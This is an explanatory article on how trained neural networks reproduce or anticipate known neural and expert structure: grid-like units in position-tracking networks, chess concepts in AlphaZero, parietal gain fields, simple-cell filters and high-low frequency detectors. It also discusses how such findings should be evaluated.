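# Scientific Structure Found Inside Trained Neural Networks: Grid Cells, AlphaZero's Chess and What Such Findings Show

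## What it means for a trained network to reveal structure

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers until the program does some task well, without anyone writing down a method for the task. Researchers who examine trained networks sometimes find structure that scientists or expert players already knew about, and in a few cases structure that seems to be new. The two best-studied cases concern the brain's sense of position and the game of chess.

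Rats have neurons called grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. As a rat walks around, each grid cell fires at spots that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor, with every spot equally distant from its six neighbours. Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005) first described the pattern in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a network of 100 artificial units to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and heading. The task had no lattice in it, but some units were active at regularly spaced spots, much as grid cells are. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, also reported grid-like units in a network that tracked position.

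DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could read many human chess concepts, such as whether the player to move is in check, from the network's internal numbers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later looked for concepts that human players did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

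### How training works

A network's hidden units sit between its input and its output. Each holds a number, called its activation, that depends on the input. To compute an activation, the network takes a weighted sum of the numbers that feed into the unit, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training changes only the weights and constants.

Training needs a task and a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output lies from the desired output. Cueva and Wei used the squared error, averaged over trials, time steps and the two coordinates. If the simulated animal stands at (0.5, 0.2) and the network outputs (0.4, 0.4), the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, and their average is 0.025. The usual way to bring the loss down is gradient descent. The computer works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and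 how steeply, moves each weight a small step in the helpful direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. (Cueva and Wei used a more elaborate relative of this procedure, the Hessian-free algorithm.)

A loss often includes terms besides the error. Cueva and Wei added a penalty on large input and output weights, and another on the squared activity of the units to represent the metabolic cost of firing. Neither the penalties nor the coordinates contain a lattice, but they were chosen by people, and researchers later disputed whether such choices helped produce the grids.

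Tracking position also takes memory, since the current position depends on every movement so far. A recurrent network supplies it by feeding its own previous state back in at each time step. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, write the standard update as

g(t+1) = σ(W g(t) + I a(t) + b)

Here g(t) is the list of activations at time t, a(t) is the latest movement, W and I are tables of weights, b is a list of constants and σ is the fixed curve. The movement a(t) contains no information about where the animal started or how far it has come. So if the network outputs the right coordinates after several hundred steps, g(t) must have contained an estimate of position throughout, which is why researchers look for it there.

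### Looking inside

Neuroscientists used rate maps, which show how active a neuron is at each position in a room, long before they had trained networks to apply them to. Cueva and Wei made the same kind of map for each hidden unit by plotting its mean activity against the simulated animal's location, and could then compare the two sets of maps.

Rate maps work when the researcher knows what to plot activity against, such as physical location. Chess has no physical location to plot, so McGrath and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The researcher writes a function c that gives the value of a concept in any position, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Then, with the network frozen, the computer fits weights w and a constant b so that w·z + b is as close as possible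 to c, where z is the list of activations in one layer. (For yes-or-no concepts, a further function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1.) McGrath and colleagues fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and scored it on positions not used in the fitting. They did this for 116 concepts of their own and for components of the evaluation formula in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine.

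A high probe score means that a weighted sum can pick up the information. That information may not have come from training, because some concepts are easy to read off the raw board, and a probe can also exploit the way a network with random weights transforms the board. McGrath and colleagues therefore also probed the input and the untrained network, and looked for improvement over both. A high score also does not show that the network uses the information, and they acknowledge that their method shows correlation, not causation.

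Showing causation requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what stops working. If the network still tracks position as well as before when all its grid-like units are silenced, those units were not doing the tracking, however clear their rate maps.

### Place cells, grid cells and path integration

John O'Keefe discovered place cells in 1971 (Nobel Assembly, *Press release*, 2014). These neurons in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular place. Jeffery (2024) writes in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* that a place cell typically has only one or two such places in a small laboratory enclosure, and that it fires there whichever way the animal is facing.

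Grid cells are far more regular. In a circular enclosure two metres wide, Hafting and colleagues found that the distance between neighbouring firing spots varied from 39 to 73 cm across cells but hardly at all within one cell's grid. Cells recorded at the same spot in the brain had grids with the same spacing and orientation, differing only in position. When the experimenters rotated a card on the wall by 90 degrees, the grid rotated with it, so landmarks affect its alignment. But the grid persisted through half an hour of total darkness, which suggested that the rat's own movements maintain it.

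A grid module is a group of grid cells with the same spacing and orientation. In *Network mechanisms of grid cells*, Moser, Moser and Roudi (2014) report that recordings of nearly 1,000 cells in 15 rats showed spacing rising in discrete steps, by a factor of about 1.42 on average. They estimated that a rat has fewer than ten modules.

Most researchers think the main function of grid cells is path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. A rat that leaves its nest in the dark and runs 3 m east and then 4 m north can add the two legs to work out where it is, then run 5 m straight back to the south-west. Errors also add up. In *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025) had mice search for a lever in darkness and then run home, and the mice missed by more after longer searches.

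Grid cells can together encode an animal's position, even though a single cell fires at many regularly spaced spots and its firing doesn't show which one the animal is at. A simplified example on a straight track shows how. Suppose two modules of grid cells have spacings of 50 and 70 cm, and each registers only how far the animal is past the last lattice point. The animal starts at zero and runs 90 cm forward, 20 back and 60 forward. The 50 cm module goes from 0 to 40, to 20, to 30. The 70 cm module goes from 0 to 20, to 0, to 60. The 50 cm module's reading of 30 fits positions 30, 80, 130, 180 and so on. But within the first 350 cm of track, the pair (30, 60) occurs only at 130 cm, where the animal is.

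Updating was also easy, and Dorrell and Whittington emphasize this most. Inside a module, the active cell and the latest movement together determine which cell should be active next, no matter which of its firing spots the animal is on. Place cells are as easy to update but need a separate cell for every location. Cells with several irregularly scattered firing spots could cover more ground, but the brain would have to learn a separate update for each combination of active cells. Dorrell and Whittington also cite an animal experiment that is about as close to an ablation as work on living brains gets. Removing one type of receptor disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other position-sensitive cells intact.

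In a recent study, Peng and colleagues recorded 931 grid cells in mice and saw the familiar lattice while the animals foraged at random. The lattice disappeared when the same mice had to find their way home, because the cells kept re-anchoring their pattern, for instance to a lever. Modellers are therefore trying to reproduce the lattice seen in wandering animals. That is a fair target for networks whose simulated animals also wander, but it may be a poorer guide to what grid cells do when an animal is travelling to a particular place.

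### AlphaZero in outline

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which is built around a single network with two outputs. For a position s, the network gives move probabilities p and a value v, which estimates the result of the game from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win).

The network does not choose moves alone. From the current position a tree search plays out many short continuations, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that lead to positions with a high value and that the search has not yet tried often. The number of visits to each move then gives a second, usually better, list of probabilities, π. AlphaZero picks its moves from π for both sides until the game ends with some result z. This is self-play: training a game-playing system only on games that it plays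 against itself. The loss for each position is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves and θ stands for all the network's weights. Its first term pulls the value towards what actually happened, so that a value of 0.6 in a game that ended in a draw costs 0.36. The middle term pulls the network's immediate move probabilities towards those that the search arrived at, and the last discourages large weights. As the network improves, the search that uses it improves, and the search in turn provides better targets for the network.

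Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero from random weights for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. After four hours it outperformed Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. In a 100-game match it lost no games, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The same algorithm also learned Go and shogi, with a separate network for each game. People supplied the rules, a way of encoding the board and the general design of the network. They did not tell it that a queen is worth more than a pawn, whereas Stockfish judged positions by hand-made features such as pawn structure and king safety.

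### Rediscovery, explanation and discovery

Reports about structure inside networks often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is rediscovery, meaning that the trained model contains a structure people already knew. Supporting it requires a stated measure of resemblance and a comparison with something that should not show the structure, such as the same network before training. One also has to ask where the structure came from. McGrath and colleagues point out that earlier work found human concepts in image classifiers and language models trained on human-made data, so the concepts could have come from the data. This could not have happened with AlphaZero, which trained without human games. Cueva and Wei could likewise say that nothing in their network's input was periodic. Their term "grid-like" was accurate, because the match with grid cells was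 loose. The units' patterns repeated only a few times, and in a square arena they tended to form a rectangular lattice, whereas rats often show a hexagonal one even in square boxes.

A bolder claim is that the model explains why the brain, or the expert, has the structure. In the abstract of *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, Banino and colleagues say that their result provides a "normative perspective" on grid cells. A normative account says that the brain works a certain way because doing so solves a problem well. In chess, the counterpart would be that players care about king safety because the game rewards it, and not merely because their teachers taught them to. A single network with grids in it shows only that the task and the pattern are compatible. To show that the task explains the pattern, researchers have to vary the setup. The pattern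 should disappear when they remove the supposed reason for it, and it should survive changes to details that have no counterpart in the brain. If the account says that the grid units track position, ablating them should also make tracking worse.

It also helps if the account explains more than the feature that prompted it. Dorrell and Whittington list four facts that a theory of grid cells should reproduce, and a model that produces only the hexagonal lattice reproduces just one of them. The other three are the shifted copies within a module, the existence of several modules, and the cells that respond to a lattice position and a heading together.

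Discovery means finding a structure in the model that nobody knew about, then confirming it with evidence from outside the model. Linear probes like those described above cannot make discoveries on their own, because someone must specify a concept before training a probe to detect it. Schut and colleagues distinguish discovery from rediscovery using two overlapping sets, M for the machine's knowledge and H for human knowledge. Rediscovered concepts lie in the overlap. To find concepts in M but outside H, they identified candidates without human labels and then checked that these were new, using human games as a proxy for human knowledge.

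Novelty is not enough, because a new pattern in a network can still be an accident of its training. In chess, a fairly easy outside check is whether strong players find better moves after studying the idea. In neuroscience, the check requires experiments on animals. Cueva and Wei trained networks only in a square arena and got rectangular grids, and they suggested that rats raised in a single square enclosure might have square grids too. This would count as a discovery if someone raised rats that way and found square grids in their brains.

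## Visual and parietal cells in trained networks, from 1988 on

Neuroscientists were comparing trained networks with brain cells thirty years before Cueva and Wei reported their grid-like units. Most of the early work concerned vision, and the brain cells had usually been recorded already, so a network could only reproduce a known kind of cell and perhaps help to explain it. But in 2020 researchers described an unfamiliar kind of unit in image-recognition networks, and a different group later reported similar neurons in mice.

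### Eye position and area 7a

Where an object's image falls on the retina depends on where the eyes are pointing. To reach for the object, an animal needs to know the object's position relative to its own head or body. If the eyes point 20 degrees to the left and the object appears 30 degrees to the right of the centre of gaze, the object is 10 degrees to the right of straight ahead. People with damage to the posterior parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, often have normal fields of vision but reach inaccurately for what they see. This made the region a good place to look for cells that combine the two angles.

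Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, describe both the recordings from one part of this region, area 7a, and a network built to account for them. (They published the same network in *Nature* that year, as Zipser and Andersen.) In the recordings, a monkey kept its head still and looked at each of nine points in turn, while a light flashed at the same place on its retina every time. Most cells responded more strongly for some eye positions than for others. Yet each cell's receptive field, the area in which a stimulus affects the cell, stayed where it was on the retina. Andersen and Zipser summarized this as a multiplication:

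A = G(eₓ, e_y) × W(rₓ, r_y)

Here A is the firing rate, W is the cell's response to a flash at retinal position r, and G is a gain that depends on eye position e. If W is 20 spikes a second for some flash, the cell fires at 20 when the gain is 1 and at 10 when it is 0.5. A less well placed flash at full gain could also produce a rate of 10, so working out the object's location relative to the head requires combining the responses of many cells. The experimenters never found a cell that signalled head-centred location regardless of eye position.

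Of the 87 neurons recorded at a full set of eye positions, 16 showed no effect of eye position on the response to the flash. Among the others, the gain usually rose steadily in one direction, like a tilted plane. A plane described the gain best in 39% of them and partly in another 38%.

The network had a grid of 10 by 10 retinal inputs and four inputs for eye position. Zipser and Andersen trained it to output the location of the stimulus relative to the head. They started from random weights and used back-propagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight in a layered network affects the error. After about 1,000 training trials, the error was smaller than 8 degrees, the distance between neighbouring retinal inputs. The hidden units had receptive fields fixed on the retina and responses that grew or shrank with eye position, in roughly the planar way seen in the monkeys.

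The units only add up their inputs, but they end up multiplying because each unit applies an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), to its sum. Suppose a flash always adds 2 to the sum. If the eye-position input is −4, the flash raises the unit's activation from 0.02 to 0.12. If the eye-position input is −2, the same flash raises it from 0.12 to 0.50, almost four times as much. On this part of the curve, a unit with more background activity also responds more to flashes. Near the top of the curve, a unit with more background activity responds less, because it is already almost fully active and can't rise much further. Andersen and Zipser had seen both patterns in the brain.

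Zipser later recalled that he had given the network a hidden layer the task did not require, and that the properties of its units were unexpected. By his account, the units matched about half the neurons in area 7a in considerable detail. That is impressive for such a small model, but some of the match came from the design, because the retinal and eye-position inputs were modelled on cells recorded in that area. Andersen and Zipser acknowledged that the comparison of receptive-field shapes was qualitative. The neurons' most complicated shapes looked more like those of the untrained network than the trained one. No version of the network produced the gain fields with a peak in the middle that they found in 22% of cells.

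Andersen and Zipser needed several versions of their network to cover the cells that did fit. When training could adjust each unit's threshold (the constant added to its sum), background activity and visual response mostly rose and fell together, as in 28% of the planar cells. Fixing the thresholds produced units whose background activity changed little, as in another 48%. The remaining 24% looked more like the hidden units of a network whose outputs each preferred one location, instead of rising steadily from one side to the other. Andersen and Zipser took this as a hint that the parietal cortex might use two kinds of output. It could also be that three networks matched more cells than one because there were more to choose from. The form of the output a network is trained to produce became a much bigger issue in the work on grid cells.

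Another weakness of the earlier models was their use of back-propagation, since few people thought the brain learned that way. Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan, in *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, trained a network on the same problem by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal guides the changes in the weights. This network behaved much like the earlier ones and like neurons in area 7a. So the result did not depend on one learning rule, although it still depended on the inputs and outputs the modellers had chosen.

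### Sparse coding and simple cells

The parietal network learned from correct answers supplied by its trainers. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) instead used only photographs of natural scenes, without answers. They wanted to explain simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex. A simple cell responds to a small region of the image (localized), to bars or edges at a particular angle (oriented), and to detail within a limited range of sizes (bandpass). Earlier attempts to learn a full set of filters with all three properties from natural images had failed.

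Olshausen and Field described each patch of image I as a sum of learned patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ. The coefficients play the part of neurons, since each measures how strongly its pattern is present. Training minimized

E = Σ [I(x,y) − Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term sums the squared difference between the real patch and its reconstruction at each pixel, so it penalizes lost information. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is slightly larger for descriptions that use many coefficients than for those that use a few strongly. λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty, and σ sets the scale of the coefficients.

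One of the functions they used for S was log(1 + x²). With σ set to 1, coefficients of 3 and 4 have a penalty of log 10 + log 17, or about 5.1. Coefficients of 5 and 0 have the same sum of squares, 25, but a penalty of only log 26, or about 3.3. The reconstruction term is needed because setting every coefficient to zero would otherwise minimise the penalty. Without the penalty, many different sets of patterns would reconstruct the patches equally well, and small edges would have no advantage. Together the terms push the algorithm towards patterns that can each account for much of an image on their own.

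For each patch, the learning algorithm held the patterns fixed and searched for the best coefficients, and after every 100 patches it adjusted the patterns by gradient descent. Olshausen and Field ran it on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten pictures of the American northwest, with about 400,000 presentations in all. They first filtered the pictures so that coarse structure would not dominate the error. The vast majority of the 192 learned patterns were localized, and the patterns were oriented and came in different sizes.

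To compare the learned patterns with simple cells, Olshausen and Field mapped how each coefficient responded to spots of light, much as a physiologist maps a neuron. On average, a learned pattern covered a range of spatial frequencies 1.1 octaves wide, compared with about 1.5 in published measurements of simple cells. Spatial frequency is how finely a pattern varies across space, and an octave is a doubling of it. The learned patterns were also 1.3 times as long as they were wide on average, compared with about 2 for simple cells. The match is fair on both measures, though the real cells are noticeably more elongated.

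The controls strengthen the case. Principal-components analysis, a standard method that looks for the patterns accounting for the most variance, gave patterns spread across the whole patch, and they looked the same for images whose edges had been scrambled away. When Olshausen and Field fed their own algorithm artificial images built from isolated pixels or full-width gratings, it recovered the pixels or the gratings. The edge-like patterns therefore reflected something in natural scenes, since the algorithm did not produce them from every input.

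This is a normative account of the kind described earlier, in which simple cells look as they do because such filters describe natural scenes efficiently. But the paper shows only that the two terms are sufficient, and something else might be too. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call it widely accepted that the first layer of vision networks trained on natural images learns Gabor filters, which are small striped patches that fade out at the edges. Many of these networks learn to classify pictures and have no explicit sparsity penalty, so oriented filters are weak evidence for any one theory of what V1 is for. Olshausen and Field also left unexplained some properties of simple cells, such as their preference for one direction of motion, and the more complicated responses of cells further into the visual system.

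### Recognition networks and higher visual cortex

Training on a task made the most difference in those later stages. Yamins and colleagues (2014) studied the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the brain's pathway for recognizing objects. Their models were convolutional networks trained to recognize objects in images. Each layer of such a network applies the same small filters at every position in its input. *STSBench* (2026), which presents a dataset of recordings from monkey visual cortex, describes the work as a landmark because such networks were highly predictive of neurons in IT. Later studies found that the order of the layers also matched the order of the visual areas, with early layers best predicting V1 and later ones best predicting the intermediate area V4 and IT.

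Predicting a neuron's responses here means fitting a weighted sum of hidden-unit activations to its responses to some of the images, then correlating the predicted and recorded responses to others. No single hidden unit has to resemble the neuron. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, but a neuron's response varies somewhat across repeated showings of the same picture, so researchers often divide the correlation by the highest value this noise allows. A raw 0.6 with a ceiling of 0.8 becomes 0.75. The procedure resembles a linear probe with a neuron's firing in place of a concept, and a high score doesn't show that the network and the brain arrive at the information in the same way.

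It is also unclear how much of the score comes from training the network to recognize objects. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) compared networks trained on many different tasks. In most of them, the best layer for predicting V4 was deeper than the best layer for predicting V1. An untrained network with the same architecture did not show this order, so having many layers is not enough to produce it. The order was also absent in networks trained to find two-dimensional edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points.

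In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict brain-scanner measurements from areas V1 to V4 in people, instead of training them on a visual task. The networks learned non-hierarchical representations. The neat correspondence between layers and brain areas may therefore depend a good deal on how researchers train recognition networks.

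Recognition is not the best training goal for modeling every part of the visual system. One exception is the dorsal stream, a second pathway that handles motion among other things. According to *STSBench*, Mineault and colleagues compared networks trained to recognize actions with networks trained to estimate the viewer's own motion, and concluded that the dorsal stream is optimized for estimating self-motion. Comparisons like this are more informative than a single high score because they test one training goal against another.

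Networks that recognize objects better may also fail to predict neural responses better, because recognition tests count only correct labels and a network can improve its score with features that no neuron shares. A more demanding test is whether a model can predict a change in the brain without data on that change. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, examined how IT changes after monkeys train on objects and reported that optimizing a layered network predicts the change. If this result holds more widely, it would be stronger evidence that recognition shapes these neurons than another correlation on still images would be.

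### High-low frequency detectors

In all these cases researchers knew the neurons' properties before they looked for them in a network. Olah and colleagues instead spent thousands of hours examining individual units in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. Some of the units they found, such as curve detectors, have counterparts in animal visual cortex. In March 2020 they also described units that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and to coarse, smooth patterns on the other. They called these high-low frequency detectors and said they had not anticipated them.

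Schubert, Voss and colleagues gave the full account in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (January 2021). They counted fifteen such units in one early layer. They had a computer adjust random noise until it activated a unit as strongly as possible, and the resulting image always had fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. Photographs that activated the units strongly often showed a sharp object, such as a hummingbird's head, against a blurred background. They also made artificial images with a fine pattern beside a coarse one and rotated them. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

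The weights showed how the detectors worked. Units in the previous layer fell into two groups, one responding to fine patterns at any angle and the other to coarse ones. On one side of its receptive field, a detector had positive weights from the fine-pattern units and negative weights from the coarse-pattern units, and on the other side the signs were reversed. In the next layer, eight of the twenty units most strongly connected to the detectors helped to find boundaries, often regardless of which side had the fine detail. This is a plausible way to separate an object from an out-of-focus background. The detectors also responded to changes of texture within an object, so they don't respond only to object boundaries.

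Schubert and colleagues found similar units in three other networks with different architectures, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. They also found candidates in a network trained on pictures of places. The units are therefore unlikely to have arisen in InceptionV1 by chance, though all the networks learned from photographs, in which blurred backgrounds are common.

Olah and colleagues had already written that artificial networks might reveal features "which were previously unknown but could then be found in biology". They added in brackets that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. They named the feature but did not say which animal or brain area to examine, and they published the remark three years before the mouse study first appeared as a preprint in March 2023.

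The mouse study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026), also used a neural network, but for another purpose. The experimenters showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of neurons in V1 at a time. Overnight they trained a network to predict each neuron's response to any image. The median correlation between predicted and recorded responses, corrected for noise, was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons. They then used the network in place of the mouse, which let them test far more images than a living animal could sit through.

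For each neuron, they first used the network to find the image that should excite it most. They then generated 20 more images, as different from one another as possible, that should each still produce at least 85% of the maximum response. Comparing the 20 images shows which features the neuron needs and which variations it tolerates. The next day they showed the images to the same neurons. On average, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image. This was somewhat less than predicted but well above the response to control images that were closer to the best image pixel by pixel.

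Many neurons had a receptive field with two parts. One part required a fixed pattern, while the other responded to any piece of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images from it. Images with a fixed part and a texture part produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, compared with only 31% for images made entirely of texture. In about three quarters of the neurons, the texture part also responded best to finer detail than the fixed part did.

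This last property is the link to the high-low frequency detectors. The evidence that it helps mice find object boundaries is less direct, because it comes from the trained network's predictions and the experimenters did not show the test images to the mice. The team replaced birds and their backgrounds in photographs with striped patterns and used the network to predict which images would excite each neuron most. For 99% of the neurons, the top image contained a boundary, most often one where the fineness of the stripes changed.

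Nothing in the published work suggests that the earlier finding guided the experiment. Ding and colleagues call their approach data-driven, and their method extends an earlier one that found the single best image for each neuron. They mention the parallel with high-low frequency detectors only in their discussion section. An earlier version of the paper, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), mentions similar units in artificial networks in its abstract, but again as an intriguing likeness rather than the reason for the study. The groups may still have known of each other's ideas. Olah and colleagues thanked a Sophia Sanborn for discussing links with neuroscience, and the mouse study lists an author with the same name. The mouse researchers also named one group of neurons "texture cells" after similar units in recognition networks.

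So the model result came first, and it is closer to a discovery in the sense defined earlier than anything else in this section. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), an informal report from the company where Olah then worked, refers more generally to findings in artificial networks "foreshadowing results in biological neuroscience". "Foreshadowing" is a reasonable word for this case. Saying that the network's prediction passed a test would overstate the result, because nobody designed the experiment to test it or decided in advance how close the resemblance should be. But the experimenters were not looking for high-low frequency detectors, so they had less opportunity to see them where there were none.

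The resemblance is also incomplete. A high-low frequency detector in InceptionV1 takes its coarse side from units that respond to various coarse patterns. The mouse neurons respond only when that side contains one particular pattern, though the pattern on the textured side can vary. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the outside world, to be tested independently of the model. Such a test would be quite easy to set up here, since experimenters could show mice the artificial images that Schubert and colleagues used, changing the coarse pattern while keeping it coarse. If the neurons kept responding, they would be much more like the network's units than the present recordings suggest.

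## Grid-like units in networks trained to track position

The networks in the grid-cell experiments usually receive only a simulated animal's movements, unlike earlier vision networks, which learned from images. Cueva and Wei trained a small network and found units whose activity formed square lattices. Banino and colleagues used a more complicated network and reported hexagonal lattices, although a later comparison cast doubt on how hexagonal they were.

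### The standard experiment

The experiment simulates an animal in an empty room, often a square 2.2 metres on a side. At each time step, a program turns the animal slightly at random and moves it forward, keeping it inside the walls. This produces a list of movements and a matching list of positions. The network receives the movements one at a time and has to output the position after each. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, trained a network of 4,096 hidden units on 10,000 batches of 200 walks, each 20 steps long.

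After training, the researchers send the animal on more walks and draw a rate map for each hidden unit. They divide the floor into small squares and average the unit's activity in each one.

Experimenters also have to choose what the network is trained to output. Cueva and Wei used the animal's coordinates. Banino and colleagues, and later Sorscher and colleagues, instead used the activity of a population of simulated place cells.

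Cueva and Wei write the network's update as a differential equation. In the step-by-step version that a computer runs, it becomes

xᵢ(t+1) = 0.9 xᵢ(t) + 0.1 [Σ Wᵢⱼ uⱼ(t) + Σ Vᵢₖ Iₖ(t) + bᵢ + ξᵢ(t)]

Here xᵢ is a running total for unit i, and uᵢ = tanh(xᵢ) is the unit's activation, which the S-shaped tanh function keeps between −1 and 1. One sum adds the activations of all the units, weighted by W, and the other adds the animal's speed and direction I, weighted by V. The term bᵢ is a constant, and ξᵢ is random noise.

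If a unit's running total is 0.5 and the terms in the bracket add up to 1.5, the new total is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6 and the activation is about 0.54. If the bracket stayed at zero, the total would lose more than half its value in seven steps. The training walks were 500 steps long, so the network can remember a position only if training produces recurrent weights that make the units keep one another active. The equation also allows negative activations, although a neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and allowing them later proved important for the shape of the lattice.

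### The grid score

People easily see hexagons in a blotchy picture, so researchers usually score rate maps with a formula that neuroscientists developed for real neurons. They first compute an autocorrelogram, which shows how well the rate map correlates with a copy of itself at every possible shift. The correlation is high when a shift moves each lattice point onto a neighboring one. A hexagonal lattice gives a peak in the middle, where the copy hasn't moved, and a ring of six peaks around it.

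The computer then tests whether the ring has sixfold symmetry. In the version that *Perineuronal nets stabilize the grid cell network* describes, it masks the central peak and everything outside the ring, rotates the rest in steps of 30 degrees, and correlates each rotated copy with the unrotated one. A hexagonal ring matches itself after 60 and 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150. The score is

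grid score = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

where r₆₀ is the correlation after a 60-degree rotation, and so on. Suppose r₆₀ and r₁₂₀ are 0.8 and 0.7 and the other three are −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4. The score is then 0.7 − (−0.2) = 0.9. A square lattice matches itself after 90 degrees instead. If r₉₀ is 0.9 and the other four are 0.1, the score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so a perfectly regular square lattice scores worse than many irregular maps. For this reason *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats* reports a separate square score, which compares rotations of 90 and 180 degrees with 45, 135 and 225.

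The score is also a single number for the whole map, so it can miss local faults. Weber and Sprekeler (2019), in *A local measure of symmetry and orientation for individual spikes*, tested it on artificial grids that they distorted by known amounts. Perfect grids scored about 1.5 and randomly placed firing spots about −0.5. Small random shifts of the spots barely changed the score, because the autocorrelogram averages them out, but medium-sized shifts made it fall sharply. It also dropped suddenly when they slanted the whole lattice, a distortion also found in real grid cells. The score can also depend on which six peaks the computer picks. *Entorhinal cortex receptive fields are modulated by spatial attention, even without movement* warns that the nearest six may include one that is only noise.

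To count grid cells, researchers also need a cutoff for the score, and Weber and Sprekeler found published cutoffs ranging from 0 to 0.75. Alternatively, researchers can shuffle each cell's spikes many times and require the real score to beat 95% of the scores from the shuffled data. Even then, the count depends on which score they use. Weber and Sprekeler applied this rule to 619 recorded cells. They found 170 grid cells with the standard score and 196 with a score of their own, but only 116 cells were on both lists.

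The cutoff can change the result for an artificial network even more. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network of 2,048 units to predict what a simulated animal would sense next. They counted 58 grid-like units with a cutoff of 0.3 and 542 with a cutoff of 0.1. The percentage of a network's units that are grid-like is therefore hard to interpret without the cutoff and the maps.

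### Cueva and Wei's square grids

Cueva and Wei sorted their units by examining the rate maps, not by grid score. This suited their results, since the lattices they found in the square arena would have failed the standard grid-score test. When they trained networks in hexagonal and triangular arenas, the lattices were closer to triangular. The arena's shape thus influenced the lattice much more than it usually does in rats.

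Training on the task was not enough to produce grids of any shape. They appeared only when Cueva and Wei penalized activity, added noise to the units, and made the animal stand still for much of the time, for example by setting its speed to zero on 90% of steps. During these pauses the network had to hold its estimate of position steady against the noise. Kanitscheider and Fiete had earlier trained recurrent networks to navigate and reported no grid-like patterns, so it was already doubtful that navigation alone would produce them.

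Noise doesn't have the same effect in every network, though. In *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy* (2026), the mean grid score fell gradually as the noise increased, whereas in Wang and colleagues' networks, grid-like patterns appeared mostly at higher noise levels. Cueva and Wei's result is therefore better read as a fact about their set-up than as a general reason why brains have grid cells.

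Many of the other units also resembled cells in the entorhinal cortex. Border units were active along a wall, usually just one, and band units in parallel stripes. Others responded mainly to the direction of movement, and most of the rest had stable but irregular maps. Cueva and Wei saw this variety as an advantage over earlier hand-built models, which produced only grid cells. But matches are easier to find because the cortex contains so many types of cell, including irregular ones, that almost any map would have a counterpart there.

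Errors in the network's position estimate grew steadily while the animal was in the open and shrank when it ran into a wall. With these corrections, the average error stayed stable over walks at least 10,000 times as long as those in training. Cueva and Wei thought the border units might be responsible for the corrections, but they didn't ablate the units to test this.

Cueva and Wei also compared training with development. Early in training, all the units looked like border units, and the grid-like ones took on their final patterns only later. In rats, border cells are present about two weeks after birth, while grid cells mature at about four weeks. The order is the same, but with only two events it could match by chance. Cueva and Wei suggested that border responses are easier for a network to produce, which would explain the order without implying that brains learn as the network does.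 Recordings from rat pups in 2026 made a closer comparison possible.

In their abstract, they concluded that these cell types "may be a natural solution for representing space efficiently". In the discussion, they went further and called the general agreement strong evidence that the entorhinal cortex may provide an efficient code for location. That claim seems too strong for a network with square grids, though they were open about its other shortcomings: its grids did not come in several sizes, its training method was biologically implausible, and its connections did not resemble those in standard models of grid cells.

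### Banino and colleagues' hexagonal units

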